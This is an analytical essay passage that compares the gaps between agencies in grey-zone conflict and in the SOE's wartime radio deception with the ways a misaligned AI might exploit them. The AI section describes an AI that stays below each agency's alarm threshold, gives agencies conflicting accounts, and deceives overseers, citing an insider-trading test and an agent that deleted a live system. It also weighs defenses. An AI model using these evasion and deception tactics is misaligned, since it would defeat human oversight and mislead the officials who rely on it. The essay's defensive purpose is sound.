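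The case that the gaps are being exploited intentionally is stronger here than for the hackers, because the state controls the coast guard and chooses which ships to send. Hybrid CoE's *China's maritime hybrid warfare* (2026) argues that China combines these forces to stay below the threshold of armed conflict. In June 2026 China's Maritime Safety Administration sent four ships around Taiwan and described the voyage as law enforcement, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). Warships could have made the same voyage, so the choice of a civilian agency was probably deliberate.

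Individual fishing boats are harder to judge. Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Swarming* (2026) documents 270 incidents of harassment and assault by the militia since 2012 and describes its coordination with the coast guard. A count of incidents cannot show which crews had orders and which were protecting a good fishing ground. Chinese leaders might have planned the whole confrontation at Scarborough, or they might have taken advantage of one that began with ordinary fishing. Records of when the boats left port and who paid for their fuel would help distinguish the two.

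### Secrecy and trust: the captured radios

During the Second World War, Britain's sabotage service, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), dropped agents into the German-occupied Netherlands. Its radio operators included two security checks, which were small agreed signals, in each message. A captured agent was allowed to reveal the "bluff" check but had to keep the "true" one secret, so a message without the true check meant that the Germans probably controlled the radio.

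The Germans captured an SOE radio operator named Huub Lauwers in early 1942 and used his radio. He left out his security check, as SOE had taught him to do if captured, but London kept using the link and announced the arrival of more agents over it. German police were waiting where they landed. *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) puts the number of captured SOE agents at 51. According to The Independent, the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London by April 1943. The newspaper also reports that SOE told one operator he ought to use his security checks.

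Secrecy helped the Germans by limiting who could see the messages. The Dutch government in exile supplied recruits, but its officials in London could not read the original telegrams. In 1949 the British Foreign Office concluded that several technical clues meant little separately but together should have exposed the deception. If more people had read the messages, someone might have noticed the pattern, although SOE's own staff had the clues and explained them away.

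SOE also had a bitter rival, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which gathered intelligence abroad. SOE's official historian, M.R.D. Foot, wrote that SIS would gladly have strangled the newcomer "in the cradle" (cited in Durham University, 2025). If this rivalry delayed the discovery, the dates should show that SIS withheld a warning or that SOE rejected one because of its source.

| Date | Warning | What happened |
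|---|---|---|
| From early 1942 | Messages arrive without the right checks | SOE blames poor reception or forgetful agents |
| June 23, 1943 | SIS hears that the Germans have arrested eight SOE parachutists | SIS tells the Dutch services, which tell SOE; SOE's inquiry mainly doubts the source |
| Late summer 1943 | Two agents escape and send word from Switzerland | SOE, MI5 and SIS investigate and find that something is badly wrong |
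| February 1944 | The two agents reach London | Interrogators suspect that the Germans sent them, and the British jail them |

A British statement from 1949 dates the SIS report to May 1943, but in either version SIS passed it on. Rivalry may explain the indirect route through the Dutch and some of SOE's disbelief. That would account for a few months of delay at most, and SOE had not acted on the warnings in its own radio traffic for more than a year.

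The economist Van der Mandele, citing Foot, notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy had taken over their radios. In *Mission not accomplished*, a review of Foot's history, Judd (2002) attributes the disaster to wishful thinking, poor training, pressure for results and distracted leaders, but does not list rivalry with SIS as a cause.

Rivalry could still have done damage indirectly. SOE twice had to fight for its survival, which gave its officers a strong reason to believe in their apparent success. SIS had also lost nearly all the agents it landed in the Netherlands between late 1941 and mid-1942, and the Germans used code material from them to set up the deception. If the two services had been on better terms, they might have compared their losses early. Nobody knows whether SIS understood enough at the time to warn SOE, so the claim that rivalry caused most of the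 delay remains unproven.

There was also distrust between the British and the Dutch. The first head of SOE's Dutch section refused to work with the Dutch intelligence chief, François van 't Sant. Braat (2018) argues in *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence* that such cooperation depended heavily on personal loyalty, which would have made this refusal hard to overcome by formal agreement.

The Germans targeted the radio link and seem to have benefited only incidentally from the quarrel between SIS and SOE. But in other cases they deliberately tried to undermine agents' trust in SOE. Joseph Schreieder, who ran German police counterintelligence, told captured agents that an SOE officer named Bingham had betrayed them. After the war he admitted that this was a trick to break them, but the accusation followed Bingham for years.

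### Reading design into accident

"Hybrid warfare" and the "grey zone" are terms for hostile acts short of open war, often involving a mix of soldiers, criminals and civilians. The terms help officials notice connections between crimes that different police forces are investigating, but they can also lead officials to mistake accidents for parts of a plan.

Smugglers in Belarus have sent hundreds of balloons carrying cigarettes into Lithuania and Poland, repeatedly forcing Vilnius airport to close. Lithuanian authorities called this a hybrid attack. The smugglers have a commercial motive, but Belarus may also have encouraged them or chosen not to stop them. Profit is probably enough to explain the flights if their number varies with the wind and the price of cigarettes, but government involvement becomes more likely if they increase during political disputes.

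Lists of attributed incidents cannot show how much of the unexplained damage is sabotage. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators. Thieves or vandals may have been responsible for some of them, and investigators may never connect some real attacks to the state behind them.

Late discoveries can also create false patterns. European officials told the Associated Press that the Russian campaign calmed in late 2024 and early 2025, probably because Moscow wanted to please the new Trump administration. A simultaneous pause in several countries would be good evidence of central control. But ICCT later added eight incidents from early 2025 and 20 from 2024 to its count, so at least part of the apparent lull may have resulted from delays in linking attacks to Russia.

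In 1949 Ivo Mallet, a Foreign Office official, judged "stupidity, laziness or carelessness" the least unlikely explanation for the Dutch radio affair, after comparing it with treachery and two kinds of secret plan. Some Dutch writers could not believe that the British had been so careless, and claimed that London had sacrificed the agents on purpose. Jo Wolters revived the idea in a 2003 dissertation, arguing that SIS and a British deception committee had used the agents to mislead Germany. Becker and Becker reject this because no established fact supports it.

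Too much skepticism can also do harm. In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the researcher Kinga Redlowska complains that Europe was slow to see separate incidents as one campaign. Investigators can compare cases for shared recruiters, payments and travel before their governments decide whom to blame. The comparison would be useful even if an ordinary criminal gang turned out to be responsible.

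### What joint exercises find and miss

A joint exercise can expose a gap between agencies before an adversary uses it, if the organizers give each agency only the information it would have in a real case. In an exercise based on the ferry fire, the police might get a burned fuel store, the intelligence service a message from a foreign recruiter, and the coast guard a report of a fishing boat leaving in a hurry.

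Exercise organizers can test each gap separately. To test jurisdiction, they could have a simulated hacker move onto an American server at midnight and time the handover from the NSA to the FBI. To test thresholds, they could simulate a fishing boat ramming a patrol ship and ask each ministry to write down who is in charge before any of them talk. To test secrecy, they should have participants keep their real clearances, because letting everyone read everything would hide the problem.

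Trust is harder to test, but SOE's leaders could have secretly arranged for a trainee to send a practice message without the true check, to see whether anyone in London reacted. A modern agency could slip some of its test warnings into the reports of a service it tends to doubt.

Players in an exercise know that something is coming, which makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police handle 2,000 arsons a year, of which five are sabotage. Officers refer 80 percent of the sabotage cases to the intelligence service and wrongly refer 10 percent of the others. They catch four of the five but also raise about 200 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of their referrals are correct. In an exercise with a single sabotage fire, the same officers would succeed 80 percent of the time, and nobody would learn that the intelligence service could not cope with 200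 referrals. Hiding the test case among several weeks of ordinary files would give a more realistic result.

Officials may share more freely in an exercise because they don't risk losing sources, credit or budgets. Senior people often attend exercises, but a junior officer may be on duty when a real warning comes. Finding a gap also does not repair it, as Louisiana officials learned after the Hurricane Pam exercise.

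The people who write an exercise scenario can test only the gaps they already know about, so an outsider playing the adversary should choose where to attack and be free to change the plan when the defenders respond. After the agencies fix the first gap, the organizers should invite the outsider back to look for another.

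## How a misaligned AI could use the gaps between institutions

The AI agents that broke into other organizations in 2026 stopped once people noticed them. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would be more dangerous if the institutions it affected could not notice it or agree on what they had seen. The argument that it could use the gaps between them rests on four claims:

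1. Each institution sees only its own part of what the AI does.
2. The AI can act in many places at once, faster than officials can consult one another.
3. It can give each institution a different account of events.
4. Several institutions may use the same model, so their systems would make the same mistakes.

The argument does not depend on all four claims, because an AI that acted fast and in many places could exploit the gaps without lying to anyone. Even together, the claims show only that an AI would have the opportunity, and leave open whether its goals would lead it to use that opportunity.

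### What each institution can see

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 expert interviews to describe two ways in which people might lose control of an AI. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources on its own, which would require abilities that current systems have not fully shown. In the other, which they call institutional compromise, an organization itself deploys the AI, which then goes beyond what its operators intended. They think this is the nearer risk because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

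Their evidence includes a 2023 test in which an AI model traded on inside information and then gave false justifications, and an incident at Amazon's cloud business in which a coding agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. These cases show that an AI can misuse access it legitimately has, but neither involved a gap between institutions.

Bollinger and colleagues also conclude that no single institution could see all the relevant data. An agency can monitor its own AI agents, but the developer and the cloud companies hold many of the other records. One interviewee said security teams do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this would not help them stop it. Two agencies could therefore encounter the same AI and have nothing in their files to show that it was the same one.

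This is the best supported of the four claims, but it is also true of most human threats, including the one in the ferry case. The difference is that the AI might already be working inside the agencies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model in a government agency can pose much the same risk as a disloyal employee, and that programs for detecting such employees have not adapted. For example, a background investigation turned up Aldrich Ames's expensive house, but a model has no personal spending to investigate.

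### Speed and reach

In August 2026 Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, warned that AI agents may carry out future major cyberattacks. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, he said about 600 organizations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret network. He said one system's actions could cascade across the connected networks unless agencies set clear limits on their agents.

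Mathew worried about attacks and about mistakes that spread. His warning describes a gap between organizations that share a network but decide separately what their own agents may do. He did not say that an AI would play agencies against one another, and connecting to the network does not by itself give an agent access to the other organizations' files.

Attacks using AI tools are already faster than most communication between agencies. The FBI warned in November that the hacking tool ARTEX could help attackers target several organizations at once. In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). By comparison, the NSA needed one to five business days to answer sharing requests in 2001, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to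 notice OpenAI's email in 2026.

People directed those attacks, but a misaligned AI could presumably work as fast. It would have to slow down somewhat to stay unnoticed, because a burst of activity at ten agencies is likely to set off an alarm at one of them. That would give officials more time to share information.

The number of AI agents is growing quickly. Staff at the US Defense Department run them about 180,000 times a week, mostly for routine work such as drafting reports, according to Digital Today. Major General Robert Kinney, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief AI officer, expects that within two to five years, agents used by a military command's intelligence, operations, logistics and planning staffs will talk to one another. In DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026), he adds that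 a person should always take part in irreversible decisions, such as firing weapons.

Connecting agents in this way could close some gaps, because a warning could reach the logistics staff within seconds. But a false report could spread just as quickly, and if four agents repeated it, it might seem to come from four separate sources.

### Different accounts for different agencies

Suppose the investigative bureau and the city police in the ferry case use the same AI assistant. If it tells the police that the bureau is watching the boathouse, and tells the bureau that the police are, neither will send anyone. Michelle's cable telling CIA officers that the FBI already had Mihdhar's documents had a similar effect in January 2000. An AI might be able to do this without saying anything false, by stressing different facts in each summary. An article in Lawfare argues that an intelligence agency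 must check both whether a model is accurate and whether it is doing the job the agency believes it is doing.

Conflicting accounts could do the most harm in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research institute RAND in which officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible.

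| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, if possible including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. If an AI convinced the Pentagon that China was responsible and the State Department that terrorists were, the two would recommend incompatible plans. The exercises did not test this, because the players all had the same briefing. Uncertainty alone was enough to make the choice difficult.

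There is evidence, such as the trading test, that AI models can deceive a single overseer, but much less that one could keep several institutions believing different stories. Ten institutions form 45 pairs, and a conversation between any two could reveal that their stories differ. The AI would therefore depend on officials seldom talking to one another, which earlier cases show is common.

### One model in several agencies

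All 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, an AI platform that the CIA built, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. Sharing a platform makes it more likely, though not certain, that every agency relies on the same underlying model. There may also be no one responsible for checking whether they do. At the FBI, for example, an internal board reviews the bureau's 139 uses of AI case by case, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Such a board could approve a model without considering how many other agencies depend on it.

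*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters make the same mistakes. Agents running on the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that *n* agents are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

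For ten agents this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agents running on different models had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them are worth about 2.2. Mixing models helped, but much less than consulting ten unrelated experts would.

Two other papers found correlated errors in models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. It also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. An agency that buys the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects.

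*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because the paper defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

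All three papers tested models on ordinary questions, so the figures may be different for intelligence work. They also studied unintentional mistakes, which models can share without coordinating. But if training gave a model an unintended goal, every agency using that model would probably have the same problem, so an agency would learn little by asking its own copy to check another agency's.

### Illustration: pooling the alarms

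In this invented example, ten agencies each expect 4 false alarms a month and investigate if the monthly count reaches 8. A misaligned AI causes two extra alarms at each agency, so a typical agency counts 6 and doesn't investigate.

If false alarms occur independently, the standard deviation of a monthly count, its usual variation, is the square root of its average. One agency's count is

(6 − 4) / √4 = 1 standard deviation

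above normal, and an agency would see 6 or more false alarms by chance in about one month in five. Together, the agencies have 60 events when they expect 40, which is

(60 − 40) / √40 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

above normal. Chance alone would produce a total that high in only about one month in 500. Pooling ten counts multiplies the AI's effect by ten but the usual variation only by about three.

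Real counts would vary around 6, so there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one agency would reach 8 and investigate. But at least one would also reach 8 in 41 percent of ordinary months, so an agency that asked the others and heard of nothing unusual would probably dismiss its own alarm.

The calculation depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. If the agencies' counts had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 6.3 to 10.6, and 60 events would be only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. Agencies that install the same software update in the same week could easily have correlated alarms. Jay Clayton blamed the November 2026 outages partly on organizations all upgrading their systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). He also said that handoffs between systems were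 failing.

Rob Karas, a CISA official, said his team had compared a week of network outages that autumn with the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). This pooled comparison was reassuring, although a simple count gives a brief local failure the same weight as a nationwide halt in flights.

The insurance firm Marsh told reporters that its clients had reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. That increase is too large to be due to chance if the incidents were independent, but it doesn't show whether the cause was one attacker, many attackers with similar tools, or a flaw that many clients shared.

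A pooled total can also hide a local problem. If the AI caused four extra events at one agency and none elsewhere, that agency's count would reach 8 and it would investigate, but the pooled total of 44 would look normal. Agencies should therefore keep their own alarms when they add the pooled one.

### Reasons for doubt

Several agencies with overlapping duties have more chances to catch a misaligned AI than one agency would. But the overlap helps little if their checks are alike, for example if ten agencies all rely on the same AI monitor. An agency that notices a problem also has to convince the others.

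Removing the gaps can also create new risks, because a central pool of information is a single target. *CIA and two other spy agencies hacked, unclassified data exposed*, a Tehran Times article citing the New York Times and CNN, reports that in November 2026 hackers broke into a system for analyzing public information. The breach affected the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the intelligence director's office. The article adds that hackers had reportedly also broken into the database that American police forces use to exchange information about suspects. The analysis system held no classified material, but a record of analysts' searches can still reveal what worries them.

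The most important objection is that no publicly known incident shows an AI setting agencies against each other. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no confirmed real case of lost control on which to test their methods. OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another that summer, but there is no sign that they tried to exploit a disagreement between institutions, and people caused the delays in passing on warnings afterward.

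Later events have not changed this. The intruders who broke into the spy agencies reportedly used ARTEX, but investigators do not know who they were, and nobody has reported that the tool acted on its own. Officials denied that hackers had caused the November outages. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford, said that a common agent behind these events seemed "very unlikely, but we can't rule out that possibility".

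One disputed case involves an agent on a network that several agencies use. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* relays a Wired report that an Accenture contractor connected an AI agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for two months, and that the agent sent login details to an outside website. Wired's source said the contractor never reported the problem. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. Even if they are true, a person gave the agent its access and task, and nothing suggests that it had a plan of its own.

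The lack of known cases is some evidence that misaligned AIs are not exploiting gaps between institutions now. One of the experts in *Signals in the Noise* expected the first rogue systems to behave strangely rather than skillfully, and clumsy attempts should be easier to spot. But security teams that do not record whether AI was involved could miss the connection between several odd events. The lack of cases so far is also little evidence about more capable systems that agencies have not yet deployed.

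### Defenses and their costs

| Defense | What it would make harder for the AI | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counts of unusual events | Staying below each agency's alarm | Common definitions, false alarms, staff to follow up |
| Shared case files | The same, with enough detail to investigate | A valuable target for thieves, risk to sources |
| Verified channels between officials | Giving agencies different accounts | Delay, and people on duty at both ends |
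| Models from several developers | Relying on every agency to make the same mistake | More contracts, security reviews and training |
| Limits on agents and human approval | Acting widely before anyone can object | Slower work, careless approvals |
| Response plans agreed in advance | Dividing governments during a crisis | Upkeep, and commitments that some will avoid |

Sharing counts of events is probably the best place to start. Each agency could send a few numbers a month and keep the underlying reports, so anyone who stole the numbers would learn little. The agencies would need to agree on what counts as an event, and somebody would have to ask for details when the total looked high.

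*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that shared reporting works only if it covers the relevant organizations. In the illustration, if only four of the ten agencies took part, they would together count 24 events instead of the expected 16, only 2 standard deviations above normal. The agencies that stayed out would save some work but weaken the alarm for everyone.

A verified channel can be as simple as a telephone call between two officials who already know each other's numbers. Before an agency acts on or dismisses something it knows only from an AI system, an official should confirm it with a person at the other agency. In the ferry case, one call about the boathouse would be enough. Officials could not do this for every routine message, so they would have to keep it for warnings and for decisions that are hard to reverse.

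Using several models costs more, and the evidence about correlated errors suggests it is only partly effective. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on investment management, warns that a shared model can turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". It recommends combining models from several developers with conventional software that does not depend on them. Intelligence agencies could likewise have some analysts write down their conclusions before reading the model's.

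Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence agencies' chief information officer, warned at the same conference as Mathew that automated systems can make thousands of changes in a short time. If agents proposed 1,000 changes a day and a person spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 83 hours, or a full day's work for ten people. If an agency assigned only two people, they would have to rush their approvals. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports of officers who approved an AI system's proposed military targets in as little as 20 seconds. It would be better to let agents make small, reversible changes without approval and give reviewers enough time for the rest.

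Governments also need to decide in advance what they would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a simulated wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks, so they wanted independent experts who could test it.

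In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps before an emergency. Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms would damage the system's credibility and that the plans would need constant updating. Participants would also be tempted to leave the burden to others, for the same reason that an agency withholds a lead when it would get little of the credit.

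Such plans could begin with what RAND's players called "no-regret" options, including strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that an attacker may have compromised. These measures would help whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI, so agencies could carry them out together while still arguing about the cause.
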